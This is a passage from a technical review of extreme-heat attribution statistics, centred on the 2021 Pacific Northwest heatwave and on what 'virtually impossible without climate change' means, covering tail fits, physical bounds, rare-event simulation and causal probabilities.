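The fitted distributions give p1 under 2021 conditions. They give p0 with greenhouse gases lowered to their 1950 level and everything else unchanged. The table shows how many stations had a 2021 maximum above the median estimate of their upper bound.

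| Model | Above the bound, 2021 conditions | Above the bound, 1950 greenhouse gases |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stations, greenhouse gases only | 38.1% | 46.3% |
| Separate stations, all variables | 28.1% | 40.3% |
| Smooth parameters, all variables | 10.3% | 31.3% |
| Smooth parameters, all variables, copula | 3.4% | 14.2% |

The last improvement depends partly on the urban variable, since removing it from the full model leaves 9.4% of stations above the bound. In the full model, greenhouse gases added since 1950 at least tripled the probability of the 2021 temperatures at most stations. The risk ratio is still infinite at some stations and undefined at about 7%.

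The estimates of p1 are surprisingly high, generally between 5% and 30% a year. The study area includes places where the heat was not unusual, such as northern Nevada, and leaves out British Columbia, where it was worst. The estimates also apply to a summer as dry as 2021, but drought adds only about 1 °C over its whole range in this model. At a station where 2021 broke the record by several degrees, if the yearly probability were a constant 5%, the chance of 71 summers without such heat would be only about 3%. The probability was lower in earlier, cooler decades, but the model may still have made the tail too heavy in correcting a bound that was too low.

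Risser, Zhang and Wehner (2024), in *Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves*, repeated the comparison at 7,992 stations around the world. They removed 1,541 yearly maxima that were at least four standard deviations above the station's typical maximum, and fitted four similar models to the remaining data. For each removed event, they calculated the probability that the fitted bound was high enough to allow it. With separate fits and greenhouse gases as the only variable, this probability was at least 90% for 16.2% of the events. With smooth parameters the share was 93.9%, and with both smooth parameters and a copula it was 85.7%.

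One of the events was the 38.0 °C measured near Nanaimo on Vancouver Island in 2021. The fit to that station alone gave a 10% probability that such a temperature was possible. The full model made this nearly certain and gave a risk ratio of 6.4 when comparing the greenhouse gas levels of 2022 with those of 1901. Worldwide, the full model reduced the number of undefined ratios from 406 to 51, and only 21 events had an infinite ratio.

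Checking whether a model allows an event is a weak test, because a model with an absurdly high bound would always pass. Risser and colleagues also scored the models by the probability density they gave to the removed events, and the full model clearly scored best. But a test set of only extreme values favors any model that puts more probability in the far tail, however rare such values really are. On the data used for fitting, the simplest model did best by a standard criterion. A fairer test would hold out whole years, including unexceptional ones.

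The study also gives ratios below 1 for 65% of all events, or just under 37% after correcting for the uneven spread of stations. Many of these events struck eastern North America in the 1930s, and hot extremes there have since weakened. Scientists still debate whether natural variability or an outside influence caused this cooling. The model attributes the whole long-term trend to greenhouse gases, so a ratio from a region like this is poor evidence of the gases' effect.

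Dependence between stations also matters when the event covers several places. Suppose warming raises the yearly probability of extreme heat from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 in each of two towns. The risk ratio for extreme heat in both towns in the same year is 10 if they always have it together and 100 if they have it independently.

Real heatwaves fall between these cases. In the Pacific Northwest, *Explaining the unexplainable* found that the dependence weakens as the heat becomes more extreme. The standard model keeps it constant, the assumption that inflated the results in the rainfall study by Li and Castro-Camilo. They defined their event as a high weighted total across all locations. For the two towns, overstating the dependence would instead make the ratio too low, so the direction of the error depends on how the analyst defines the event.

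### Using the form of the distribution

Yearly maxima leave out nearly all summer days. McKinnon and Simpson (2022), in *How Unexpected Was the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave?*, used every day from 15 June to 15 July to measure the skewness and kurtosis of the temperature distribution. Skewness is positive when the hot tail is longer than the cold one, and kurtosis measures how heavy both tails are.

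Much of the region has mild summers with occasional bursts of strong heat, so its skewness is positive. Across 69 stations, skewness before 2021 was a good predictor of how extreme the heatwave was relative to the station's usual variability, with a correlation of 0.76. McKinnon and Simpson used this relationship to estimate the tail in three steps:

1. For each station, they removed the seasonal cycle and the warming trend, then calculated skewness and kurtosis without the data for 2021.
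2. They searched 50 runs of the climate model CESM2, with 8,550 simulated years in total, for land areas between 40° and 70° north with the most similar skewness and kurtosis. They repeated the search for 100 resampled versions of each record.
3. They counted how many of the matching areas had ever been as hot as the station was in 2021, measured in standard deviations.

At stations where 2021 was more than 4.5 standard deviations above normal, an average of 6% of the matching areas had been that hot at least once. Dividing 0.06 by 8,550 years gives about once in 140,000 years, which the paper rounds to once in 100,000. At the most extreme station, 5.4 standard deviations above normal, no matching area came close enough to give an estimate.

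The method uses simulated weather instead of an assumed curve, so it has no fitted bound. But it relies on a single climate model and assumes that places with the same skewness and kurtosis also have the same far tail. It gives no risk ratio because the first step removes the warming. McKinnon and Simpson estimate that climate change had added about 1.5 °C since 1960.

They consider bad luck the most likely explanation for the heatwave, since the world has had about 156,000 separate weather events in 100 years (30 independent areas times 52 weeks times 100 years). However, their probability of one in 100,000 is for a whole 31-day season, and 100 years contain only about 36,000 area-months. If every area and month had the same odds, the expected number of such events would be 0.36 and the chance of at least one would be about 30%. Bad luck is still plausible, but less so than if there had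 been 156,000 chances for such an event.

McKinnon and Simpson also tested GEV fits on 351 simulated areas that had each experienced an extreme heatwave. In most cases, they fitted the distribution to the 71 years before the event. In 64% of areas, the fit assigned zero probability to a temperature that the same climate model later produced. Yet a standard goodness-of-fit test had accepted the GEV distribution in 350 of the 351 areas, so passing such a test is almost no evidence that the fitted upper bound is right.

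Goodness-of-fit tests can mislead in the other direction too. *Anthropogenic contributions to the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave* reports that adding 2021 to the station records made the fits fail at many stations, and presents this as a sign that the heatwave came from a different distribution. But adding a value because it was exceptional produces more failures even if it came from the same distribution as the rest.

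It is less clear whether warming changes the form of the distribution. At 43 of the 69 stations, the hottest 5% of days had warmed faster than the median day, but the differences were not statistically significant. In CESM2, the most extreme events become more frequent during this century than a simple shift would imply, while moderately extreme ones do not. A fit that only shifts the distribution could miss such a change.

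Tree rings offer a much longer record than thermometers. A reconstruction cited in *Explaining the unexplainable* indicates that the region's summer temperatures in 2021 were unprecedented in the last millennium. By the rule of three, 1,000 summers without one as warm imply that the yearly probability of such a summer was below about 1 in 330 in the earlier climate. This limit applies to the warmth of a whole season, so it does little to constrain the probability of a few extreme days.

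### Heavy tails and normal tails

Bjarke, Barsugli and colleagues (2022), in *When record breaking heat waves should not surprise*, also started from the region's positive skewness but reached a very different probability. They fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to temperatures in Portland and obtained a heavy tail, which has no upper bound. The fit gave the 46.7 °C of 2021 a return period of 300 to 1,000 years. They concluded that the event was rare but possible, contrary to the claim that it was "virtually impossible".

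That return period is consistent with the original analysis, in which Philip and colleagues estimated 700 years for Portland's airport. They called the event virtually impossible in a climate without human influence. The two studies disagree about that climate because of the shape of the tail. In the earlier example with a scale of 1.7 °C and a shift of 2 °C, a shape of +0.1 gives a 1,000-year event a risk ratio of only 1.8, so it would have occurred about once in 1,800 years without warming.

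To support their view, Bjarke and colleagues show that equally extreme pressure patterns in the upper air can explain the temperatures, and that this relationship has not materially changed over the record. This is good evidence that the heatwave arose from familiar processes, but weaker evidence for a heavy tail, because a bounded distribution with a higher bound could also have produced the event. Distributions fitted to yearly maximum temperatures in most of the world have a negative shape parameter, which implies an upper bound, and physics also limits how hot the air can get.

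A normal distribution lies between these extremes because its tail thins out quickly but never ends. In *It's Normal*, Krakauer (2024) found that a normal distribution can forecast yearly maximum temperatures better than a GEV distribution. This does not contradict extreme value theory, which describes the maxima of very large blocks, because a summer contains only a limited number of independent hot spells.

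The next table again uses the 1,000-year event with a scale of 1.7 °C and a shift of 2 °C. For each GEV distribution, it also shows the ratio from a normal distribution with the same average and standard deviation.

| GEV shape | Risk ratio, GEV | Risk ratio, normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 33 |
| −0.1 | 14.5 | 52 |
| −0.2 | 980,000 | 78 |
| −0.3 | infinite | 107 |

The risk ratios from the normal distribution are finite and differ only by a factor of about three, because they depend only on the size of the shift relative to the standard deviation. But they are stable because the normal distribution has no shape parameter to estimate. As with the blended distribution, a good forecast score does not establish that the tail is right at 1,000 years. If the true shape parameter were zero, a normal distribution would make the ratio ten times too high.

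### Physical limits on temperature

Air near the ground cannot keep warming indefinitely. Once it is warm enough relative to the air above, it becomes buoyant and rises. The resulting convection, often with clouds and cool downdraughts, stops further warming. Zhang and Boos (2023), in *An upper bound for extreme temperatures over midlatitude land*, used this mechanism to derive a limit, which they estimate rises about twice as fast as global temperature. Leterrier (2025), in *Modeling Earth-surface temperature extremes with physics-informed upper bounds*, writes it as

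maximum temperature = *T*₅₀₀ + (*L*/*c*)(*q*₅₀₀ − *q*ₛ) + (*g*/*c*)(*z*₅₀₀ − *z*ₛ)

Here *T*₅₀₀ is the air temperature at a pressure of 500 hPa, between 5 and 6 km up, *z*₅₀₀ is the height of that level, and *q*₅₀₀ is the most water vapour the air at that level could hold. *z*ₛ is the elevation of the ground, and *q*ₛ is the humidity of the air near it. The constants are the latent heat of water vapour (*L*), the heat capacity of air (*c*) and gravity (*g*).

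Nicolas and Hotz (2026), in *Dry and moist convective upper bounds for near-surface temperatures*, found an error in how this formula treats dry air. At very low humidity, the middle term is positive and raises the limit. But they argue that it can only lower the limit, because dry air starts to rise even without forming clouds. For land at sea level and −8 °C at the upper level, the original formula allows about 59 °C for perfectly dry air, and the corrected one allows 49 °C. If each kilogram of air contains 10 grams of water vapour, both give about 34 °C.

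Nicolas and Hotz show that temperatures exceed even the corrected limit on a small share of summer days in dry regions such as Nevada, in one case by about 4 °C. In these regions, the layer of air heated by the ground can reach the 500 hPa level, and the air closest to the surface can be much hotter than the air just above it.

Physical limits on temperature are usually well above the bounds from statistical fits. Noyelle (2023) could not rule out temperatures above 50 °C in most urban areas of Western Europe, even in the current climate. Noyelle and colleagues (2024), in *Integration of physical bound constraints to alleviate shortcomings of statistical models*, used a large ensemble from one climate model and found that mid-latitude physical bounds were 3 to 8 °C higher than those from extreme value fits.

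They then forced the statistical fit to have the physical bound. Since the bound *B* equals μ + σ/|ξ|, fixing it determines the shape once the location and scale are known:

|ξ| = σ/(*B* − μ)

A higher bound brings the shape parameter closer to zero and makes the tail longer. According to Noyelle and colleagues, this reduced the underestimation of tail risks without worsening the fit for more ordinary extremes.

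For a region with a location of 30 °C, a scale of 1.7 °C and a shape of −0.3, the bound is 35.7 °C, and a 2 °C shift makes the risk ratio for the 1,000-year event infinite. The table shows how the ratio changes when the bound is higher but the location, scale and shift stay the same. The third and fourth columns keep the event at the original temperature of 35.0 °C, while the last column uses the new distribution's own 1,000-year event.

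| Increase in the bound | Shape | Return period of 35.0 °C today | Risk ratio for 35.0 °C | Risk ratio for a 1,000-year event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | 1,000 years | infinite | infinite |
| 3 °C | −0.20 | 76 years | 51 | 95,000 |
| 5 °C | −0.16 | 51 years | 15 | 180 |
| 8 °C | −0.12 | 38 years | 8 | 30 |

Any of these increases makes the ratio finite, but the ratio's size depends heavily on which increase is right. In the Pacific Northwest, the fit without 2021 had a bound of 35.5 °C. An increase of 3 to 8 °C would raise the bound to between 38.5 and 43.5 °C, so the observed 39.7 °C would be possible over most but not all of that range.

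The formula also requires the highest possible temperature of the upper air, which analysts again have to estimate. Leterrier fits separate GEV distributions to the temperature and height of the 500 hPa level and to the dryness of surface air, then combines their three upper bounds. No temperature in 31 climate model runs covering 1850 to 2059 exceeded the combined bound. This is weak evidence that the bound is accurate, because the three extremes may never occur together and the bound could be far too high. Overestimating the bound is the safer error for attribution, since it generally makes the risk ratio too low.

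### Keeping the weather pattern fixed

Another approach takes the weather pattern of June 2021 as given and estimates how hot it would have been in a cooler climate. In *Anthropogenic contributions to the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave*, Bercos-Hickey and colleagues (2022) did this with two regional climate models. They first simulated the heatwave as it happened (a hindcast), then repeated the simulation without human influence on the climate. The heatwave was about 0.8 to 1 °C hotter in the hindcast.

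This is just below the interval of 1.2 to 2.8 °C around Philip and colleagues' estimate of 2.0 °C. Both sets of hindcasts follow the same large-scale weather, so they leave out any effect of warming on the weather pattern. They also measure only how much hotter the event was, not how its probability changed.

A formula in *On the role of moderator and mediator variables in conditional event attribution* connects the two questions. The ratio for an event given a certain weather pattern equals the ratio for event and pattern together, divided by the ratio for the pattern alone. If such heat occurs only with this pattern, it follows that

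risk ratio = ratio given the pattern × ratio for the pattern

For example, if warming makes the heat 8 times as likely when the pattern occurs and makes the pattern itself 1.5 times as likely, the full ratio is 12. If warming instead makes the pattern half as likely, the full ratio is 4. Climate models often disagree about changes in weather patterns, so the second factor can be hard to estimate.

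Fixing the pattern can prevent a p0 of zero because it brings the event closer to the middle of both distributions. For example, strong high-pressure systems dominated the summer of 2006 in central Europe. After accounting for them, the same study found that the summer's temperature was not unusually high even for a pre-industrial climate.

The choice of conditions can also remove part of the effect under study. If warming dried the soil before the 2021 heatwave, a comparison with equally dry soil in both worlds leaves out the heat that the extra dryness caused. The ratios in *Explaining the unexplainable* have this limitation because they use the drought conditions of 2021 for both p1 and p0.

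Weather forecasts can simulate the pattern using a model already shown to produce it. Forecasting centres predicted the 2021 heatwave well several days ahead. In *Heatwave attribution based on reliable operational weather forecasts*, Leach and colleagues (2024) reran such forecasts with carbon dioxide and ocean temperatures adjusted to pre-industrial conditions. They concluded that human influence had made the heatwave at least 8 times as likely, with an interval of 2 to 50.

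The starting date involves a trade-off. If the forecasts start a few days before the heatwave, most of them reproduce it, but the atmosphere and soil have little time to adjust to the cooler climate. If they start earlier, the atmosphere and soil adjust more fully, but few forecasts produce the heatwave, and the number of counterfactual forecasts that do may again be zero.

The ratio of 8 is close to the 6.4 for Nanaimo and far below the 150 from the original analysis. But the ratios estimate different quantities. The 150 is for a 1,000-year event in general, while the two lower ratios come from analyses that keep some conditions of 2021 the same in both worlds.

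### Cloning simulations to produce rare events

Ensemble boosting concentrates computing time on extreme summers, whereas a standard ensemble uses almost all of it on ordinary ones. Researchers choose a run that already contains a strong heatwave, return to a point one to three weeks earlier, make tiny changes to the simulated atmosphere and run the model again many times. Some of the new runs are hotter than the original.

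These runs can show that a model can produce a certain temperature, but estimating the probability takes another step. Suppose that heatwaves as strong as the original occur once in 100 years, and that 2 of 500 boosted runs exceed the threshold. Multiplying 1/100 by 2/500 gives a probability of about 1 in 25,000 per year. This rough estimate of the probability is likely to be too low, because it misses events that would have developed from less promising starting conditions.

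Rare-event algorithms keep track of the probabilities throughout. In a simple version, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Start 1,000 runs of the same summer from different initial states, each with a weight of 1.
2. After some weeks, stop all the runs except the hottest 100.
3. Make ten copies of each remaining run and change each copy slightly so that their weather diverges. There are again 1,000 runs, but each now has a weight of 1/10.
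4. Repeat the selection later in the summer, which reduces the weights to 1/100.
5. At the end, add up the weights of the runs that contain the event and divide by 1,000.

If 50 of the final runs contain the event, its estimated probability is 50 × 0.01/1,000 = 0.0005, or once in 2,000 years. An ordinary ensemble of 1,000 runs would have a 61% chance of not containing the event at all. Without the weights, a count of the final runs would wrongly give a probability of 5%.

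Ragone and colleagues (2018), in *Computation of extreme heat waves in climate models using a large deviation algorithm*, used a more gradual version for European heatwaves. At regular intervals, each run receives a score of exp(*kA*), where *A* is the temperature anomaly it has accumulated since the last check and *k* sets how strongly the algorithm favours hot runs. The number of copies is proportional to the score, so cool runs tend to disappear. The final weight of each run is

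weight = (product of the average scores at all checks) / exp(*k* × the run's total anomaly)

The division corrects for the oversampling of hot runs. The estimated probability is the total weight of the runs in which the event occurs, divided by the number of all runs.

Ragone and colleagues reported that the algorithm sampled extreme heatwaves more than 100 times as efficiently as ordinary simulation. In attribution, showing a ratio of at least 150 for a 1,000-year event by plain counting takes about 450,000 event-free counterfactual years. A 100-fold gain in efficiency would reduce this to the equivalent of about 4,500 years, which is close to the size of existing ensembles.

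The method suits long hot spells better than short ones. The temperature halfway through a hot summer is a useful guide to the seasonal average, but the 2021 heatwave developed within days. By the time a run looks likely to become that extreme, its copies may have too little time to develop differently before the peak. Copies also share most of their history, so 50 successful runs may descend from only a few original ones. Repeating the whole procedure therefore estimates the uncertainty more reliably than treating the runs as independent. Cloning does not correct the climate model's errors, and neither does enlarging an ensemble.

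### Machine-learned weather models

Machine-learned weather models can produce very large ensembles without cloning because they run far faster than models based on physical equations. They are trained on past weather data to predict how the atmosphere changes from one time step to the next.

A large ensemble makes the sampling error small, so the main question is whether the learned model can represent weather absent from its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained one version of the model FourCastNet on all the available data and another without any tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5. The second version was about as accurate for everyday weather but could not accurately forecast category 5 storms. When they removed strong storms in only one ocean basin from the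 training data, the model still had some skill there, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere.

Heatwaves may be easier to extrapolate than cyclones, and the second result suggests that a model could learn about heat in one region from events in another. But the test is reason for serious caution about estimates of p0, because the counterfactual climate combines extreme heat with cooler oceans, and the training data contain few or no examples of that. If a learned model tends to keep temperatures within the range of its training data, it will produce too few extreme events in both climates. The error will probably be larger in the cooler climate, where the event is further from normal, which would make the risk ratio too high.

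Researchers can check for this error with a physical climate model. They would train the learned model only on simulations of today's climate, run it for a cooler climate, and compare its hottest events with those the physical model produces in that climate. Without such a test, millions of counterfactual runs with no heatwave could mean either that the event was extremely rare without warming or that the learned model cannot produce it.

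## What "virtually impossible without climate change" means

The phrase "virtually impossible without climate change" has no agreed definition. Researchers have used it or close variants when the best estimate of the risk ratio was infinite, when the lower bound was in the hundreds, and when the best estimate was above 10,000. An event can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others.

### How the phrase came into use

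Australia's record-hot year of 2013 was an early case. According to the University of Melbourne's *Australia's hottest year was no freak event*, the record temperature never occurred in climate simulations with only natural influences, so the attributable fraction was 1. It occurred about once every ten years in simulations that also included human influences. The Conversation's *2013 was Australia's hottest year on record* describes such a year as "virtually impossible" through natural variations alone.

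The American Meteorological Society's annual collection of attribution studies made the idea better known. In *Introduction to Explaining Extreme Events of 2016 from a Climate Perspective*, Herring, Christidis and colleagues (2018) present three studies as the first in the series to find an event impossible without human influence. The studies covered the record global temperature of 2016, extreme heat across Asia, and unusually warm ocean water off Alaska, and each found an attributable fraction of 1. Herring and colleagues point out that this result depends on how well the models simulate natural variability, which also contributed to each event. Without human influence, the events would probably still have been warm, but not record-breaking.

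World Weather Attribution's *Siberian heatwave of 2020 almost impossible without climate change* (2020) applied similar wording to a finite ratio. It covers January to June 2020, when Siberia was more than 5 °C warmer than usual. The group found that climate change had made this heat at least 600 times as likely, and that it was still rarer than once in 130 years. Multiplying 130 by 600 gives 78,000 years, which is close to the figure from the Met Office, Britain's weather service, which said such heat would occur less than once in 80,000 years without human influence. For the 38 °C measured in the town of Verkhoyansk, the ratio was in the many thousands, but the group had much less confidence in it.

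*Toward Calibrated Language for Effectively Communicating the Results of Extreme Event Attribution* (Lewis, King and colleagues, 2019) proposes standard wording. Its top category, "virtually certain the event would not have happened without climate change", requires a ratio above 100 at the lower confidence bound. It uses categories instead of single numbers because ratios of 100 and 175 are unlikely to lead to different decisions. However, the lower end of the scale wrongly labels all events with ratios below 1.2 as made less likely by climate change, although a ratio of 1.1 means a 10% increase in likelihood.

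Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025) call a heatwave "virtually impossible without climate change" if the best estimate of its risk ratio is at least 10,000 (*Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*). The table shows how rare an event would be without human influence if it only just met each criterion.

| Criterion | Used by or for | Event with a 10-year return period today | Event with a 1,000-year return period today |
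|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound of 100 | Lewis and colleagues | 1,000 years | 100,000 years |
| Lower bound of 150 | Pacific Northwest, 2021 | 1,500 years | 150,000 years |
| Lower bound of 600 | Siberia, 2020 | 6,000 years | 600,000 years |
| Best estimate of 10,000 | Quilcaille and colleagues | 100,000 years | 10 million years |
| No event in the counterfactual runs | Australia, 2013 | depends on the number of runs | depends on the number of runs |

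A 1,000-year event has about an 8% chance of occurring during an 80-year lifetime, so it is unlikely but far from impossible. The risk ratio alone therefore cannot justify the phrase "virtually impossible", and readers also need to know how rare the event is today.

### The European heatwave of June 2026

The phrase can also refer to different baselines. In late June 2026, Western Europe had the most severe heatwave ever recorded over the study region. World Weather Attribution's *Fossil fuel emissions have rapidly worsened European heatwaves in just a few decades* (2026) compares the heatwave's three hottest days and nights with the climates of 1976 and 2003 rather than a pre-industrial climate. Europe set some of its earlier records in 1976 and had the century's first major heatwave in 2003.

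| | June 1976 | June 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of such hot days | virtually impossible | about 10 times less likely |
| Probability of such hot nights | virtually impossible | more than 100 times less likely |
| Days would have been cooler by | 3.5 °C | 2 °C |
| Nights would have been cooler by | 2.4 °C | 1.3 °C |

The finding for 1976 applies to June. At any time of that year, such heat would have been "highly unlikely", which is a weaker claim.

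News reports often left out the comparison with 1976. A Reuters article in the Miami Herald (2026) described the heatwave as virtually impossible without human-caused climate change, whereas ClimaMeter (2026), another attribution group, kept the comparison. The study's lead author, Theodore Keeping, also told reporters that the event would not have been possible in June without climate change, according to B360 (2026).

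That conclusion may be right, but it doesn't follow directly from the comparison. By 1976, greenhouse gases had already warmed the climate. In Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026), the climate scientist Erich Fischer explains that cooling from air pollution was temporarily masking this warming in European summers. A June without any human influence could therefore have been cooler or warmer than June 1976.

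The result for hot days also depends on the shape of the tail. If the tail thinned out exponentially and a 2 °C shift changed the probability by a factor of 10, a 3.5 °C shift would change it by a factor of only about 56. For nights, the same calculation gives a factor of at least 4,900. The daytime heat can therefore be called virtually impossible in 1976 only if the tail thins out faster than exponentially, as it does in most fits to heat extremes.

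### A quarter of 213 heatwaves

Quilcaille and colleagues applied one procedure to all the heatwaves from 2000 to 2023 in EM-DAT, an international disaster database. The database lists 226, only nine of them in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean. The researchers excluded nine of the 226 because the statistical model fitted them badly and another four because they failed other tests, leaving 213.

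For each heatwave, they averaged the temperature over the dates and region in the database and fitted a shifting GEV distribution. They included the event in the fit and limited the shape parameter to between −0.4 and 0.4. They did this for two observational datasets and up to ten climate models, then gave observations and models equal weight.

Climate change made all 213 heatwaves more likely. The smallest increase was 22%, for a heatwave in India in May 2006. The median risk ratio was about 20 for heatwaves in 2000–2009 and about 200 for those in 2010–2019. For 55 heatwaves, or 26%, the best estimate of the ratio was at least 10,000, which Quilcaille and colleagues consider equivalent to "virtually impossible" without human influence.

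The 95% interval for that count runs from 7 to 158 heatwaves, or 3% to 74% of the total, so the "one-quarter" figure is very uncertain. It is much more certain that warming made every one of these heatwaves more likely.

The 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave is one of the 55 classed as virtually impossible without climate change. For the US part of the heatwave, the best estimate of the ratio is above 10,000, but the lower bound is 7. On the scale proposed by Lewis and colleagues, which uses a slightly less strict lower bound, a value of 7 would support only "more likely due to climate change", two categories below "virtually impossible".

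### The ratio for a single producer

Quilcaille and colleagues also estimated how much each of 180 fossil fuel and cement producers, known as carbon majors, contributed to each heatwave. They counted the emissions from burning a producer's fuels as the producer's own. The carbon majors, which include companies such as ExxonMobil and state producers such as the former Soviet Union, together account for 57% of human carbon dioxide emissions since 1850.

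The calculation has five steps:

1. Run a simple climate model with all emissions, then without one producer's carbon dioxide and methane. The difference is that producer's share of global warming.
2. Subtract this share from today's warming and calculate how much the heatwave's probability falls.
3. Start without the warming from any of the contributors, add back only this producer's share, and calculate how much the probability rises.
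4. Average the two changes.
5. Divide the average by p0 and add 1:

   ratio for the producer = 1 + (average change in probability)/p0

By this measure, the former Soviet Union's emissions made 53 heatwaves at least 10,000 times as likely. Emissions from Elgaugol, the lowest-emitting producer, did the same for 16 heatwaves. Quilcaille and colleagues conclude that each producer's emissions alone would have been enough to make 16 to 53 heatwaves possible that would otherwise have been virtually impossible.

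This conclusion is much stronger than the formula supports. The second step measures the producer's effect in a world that everyone else has already warmed, where the heatwave is fairly likely. The fifth step divides that effect by p0, the heatwave's tiny probability in a world that nobody has warmed. If p0 is close to zero, almost any contribution gives an enormous ratio.

*Study links world's top oil and gas firms to 200 'more intense' heatwaves* (Tandon, 2025) reports that Saudi Aramco's emissions made the heatwaves 0.04 °C hotter on average, and 51 of them at least 10,000 times as likely. A hypothetical producer that adds 0.04 °C to a total shift of 2 °C illustrates the problem. The event is the familiar 1,000-year one, with a scale of 1.7 °C and a shape of −0.2. For simplicity, the third step starts from the counterfactual world.

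| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Today's world without this producer's warming | the event is 9% less likely |
| Counterfactual world plus this producer's warming | the event is 3.7 times as likely |
| Ratio from the formula | about 44,000 |

The producer's warming alone would shorten the return period from about 980 million years to 270 million, so the event would remain virtually impossible. The example is also too extreme for the averaging to work well, since 50 such producers would together account for more than twice the event's actual probability. Quilcaille and colleagues checked whether the contributions added up to the total and excluded the one heatwave for which they did not. But the problem remains, and it probably explains why the largest producer reaches the threshold for 53 heatwaves when all human influence together reaches it for only 55.

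The uncertainty for a single producer can be just as large. Scientific American's *Big Oil's Emissions Caused about 25 Percent of Heat Waves since 2000* reports that, by the central estimate, ExxonMobil's emissions made the 2021 heatwave more than 10,000 times as likely. The lower bound is a 19% increase in likelihood, which Quilcaille calls a "bare minimum". Readers who see only the first number in a headline can't tell that the data are also compatible with a modest effect. This matters because a county in Oregon is suing fossil fuel companies for US$52 billion over the heatwave.

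The article's headline overstates the study's finding. A quarter of the heatwaves would have been virtually impossible without any human influence, but the carbon majors caused only about half of the increase in temperature.

### Necessary and sufficient causes

To say that an event could not have happened without warming is to say that warming was necessary for it. Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015), in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, give this idea a precise form, using three probabilities from the theory of causation:

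- **PN**, the probability of necessary causation: given that human influence was present and the event occurred, the probability that it would not have occurred without that influence.
- **PS**, the probability of sufficient causation: given that human influence was absent and the event did not occur, the probability that it would have occurred with that influence.
- **PNS**, the probability of both: the probability that the event would occur with human influence and would not occur without it.

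Under two assumptions, they depend only on p1 and p0:

- PN = 1 − p0/p1
- PS = 1 − (1 − p1)/(1 − p0)
- PNS = p1 − p0

The formula for PN is the attributable fraction. Under these assumptions, that fraction is therefore both the probability that the event would not have occurred without human influence and a measure of how much the event's frequency increased.

One assumption, exogeneity, is that nothing else affects both the human influence and the event. Climate model experiments meet this condition because researchers set the greenhouse gas levels themselves. Fits to observed global temperature may not, since El Niño can affect both global temperature and local heat. Quilcaille and colleagues tested for Granger causality, meaning that past values of one series help predict another. Global temperature passed this test for 214 of 217 heatwaves, but predicting an event does not show what would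 happen without the warming. *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* (2024) recommends combining predictive and counterfactual evidence.

The other assumption, monotonicity, is that human influence never prevents an event that would otherwise have occurred. Hannart and colleagues consider this realistic for many kinds of event. It is doubtful for individual simulations, because even a tiny change can alter the weather a few weeks later and remove a heatwave as easily as create one. But if monotonicity is the only assumption that fails, the three formulas still give lower bounds. When p0 is close to zero, the lower bound on PN is close to 1, so the conclusion that warming was necessary doesn't depend on monotonicity.

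The next table shows both probabilities for an event that has a 1,000-year return period today.

| p0 | Risk ratio | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| 1 in 150,000 | 150 | 0.993 | 0.00099 |
| 0 | infinite | 1 | 0.001 |

As p0 approaches zero, PN approaches 1 and PS approaches p1. Warming may therefore have been almost certainly necessary for the heatwave but have had only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sufficient to produce it in a given year, because the right weather also had to occur.

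Hannart and colleagues illustrate this with the European summer of 2003. From the wide range of possible return periods, they chose 125 years with human influence and 1,250 years without it, which gives a PN of 0.9 and a PS of 0.0072. If the event is instead defined as at least one such summer in 200 years, both probabilities are about 0.8, so PS depends heavily on how the event is defined. The 200-year calculation overstates PS because it assumes a constant climate throughout the period.

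The distinction also shows why a single event can be attributed to climate change even though every event has several causes. Hannart and colleagues point out that rejecting attribution on those grounds means requiring a cause to be both necessary and sufficient, which would rule out most ordinary causes. They give the example of a person who fires a gun in a seemingly deserted place and hits someone a kilometre away. The shot was very unlikely to hit anyone, but the victim would have been unharmed without it.

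Courts mostly ask about necessity. The usual standard in a civil case is a probability of necessity (PN) above one half, which corresponds to a risk ratio above 2. Even the lower bound of 7 on the risk ratio for the 2021 heatwave gives a PN of 0.86, so the difference between a ratio of 150 and an infinite one may have little legal importance.

The legal "but for" test is harder to meet for a single producer. In the earlier example, removing the producer makes the event 9% less likely, so the PN for that producer is only 0.09, despite the ratio of 44,000. Many contributors could each fail the test even though their combined emissions pass it. Minnerop and Otto note in *Climate Change and Causation* that the test often excludes too much.

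### Possible today and possible without warming

An event can be possible today and virtually impossible without warming, and the Siberian study reports both for the same heat. Some critics nevertheless reject the phrase because a heavy-tailed distribution shows that the event was possible, as Bjarke and colleagues did for Portland's temperature in 2021.

The objection holds only if p0 is also not very small. With the heavy tail in the earlier example, the risk ratio of 1.8 gives a PN of only 0.44, so the event would probably have happened without warming too. Most temperature records imply a thinner tail, which makes such a low PN unlikely but does not show that p0 is almost zero. For the 2021 heatwave, the lower bound of 3.2 on the risk ratio from observations alone gives a PN of 0.69. The claim that the heatwave was virtually impossible without climate change is much stronger and also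 needs evidence from climate models.

### Whether an infinite ratio describes the climate

Another objection is that an infinite ratio reflects the upper bound of a fitted distribution, not a limit in the real climate. McKinnon and Simpson tested GEV fits and showed that this is largely correct for short heatwaves in a single region.

However, some claims of impossibility do not depend on a fitted bound. The Australian result came from simulations in which the record never occurred, although a zero count is also consistent with a small but nonzero p0. The claim is most secure when warming is large compared with year-to-year variation. The table gives the risk ratio for an event with a 10-year return period today, under two distributions with no upper bound.

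| Shift, in standard deviations | Normal distribution | Gumbel distribution (exponential tail) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 11,000 | 45 |
| 6 | 600 billion | 2,100 |

Even the exponential tail gives a risk ratio in the thousands when the shift is six standard deviations, but neither distribution makes the event nearly impossible without climate change when the shift is one. In the earlier example, the estimated shift for the 2021 heatwave was about 1.1 standard deviations, which is why the result depended heavily on the shape of the tail.

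Averages over large regions and long periods vary less than the hottest day at one station, so the same warming is a larger shift relative to their variability. This makes the claims about global temperature in 2016 and the six-month heat in Siberia easier to defend than claims about a single hot day.

### Degrees instead of ratios

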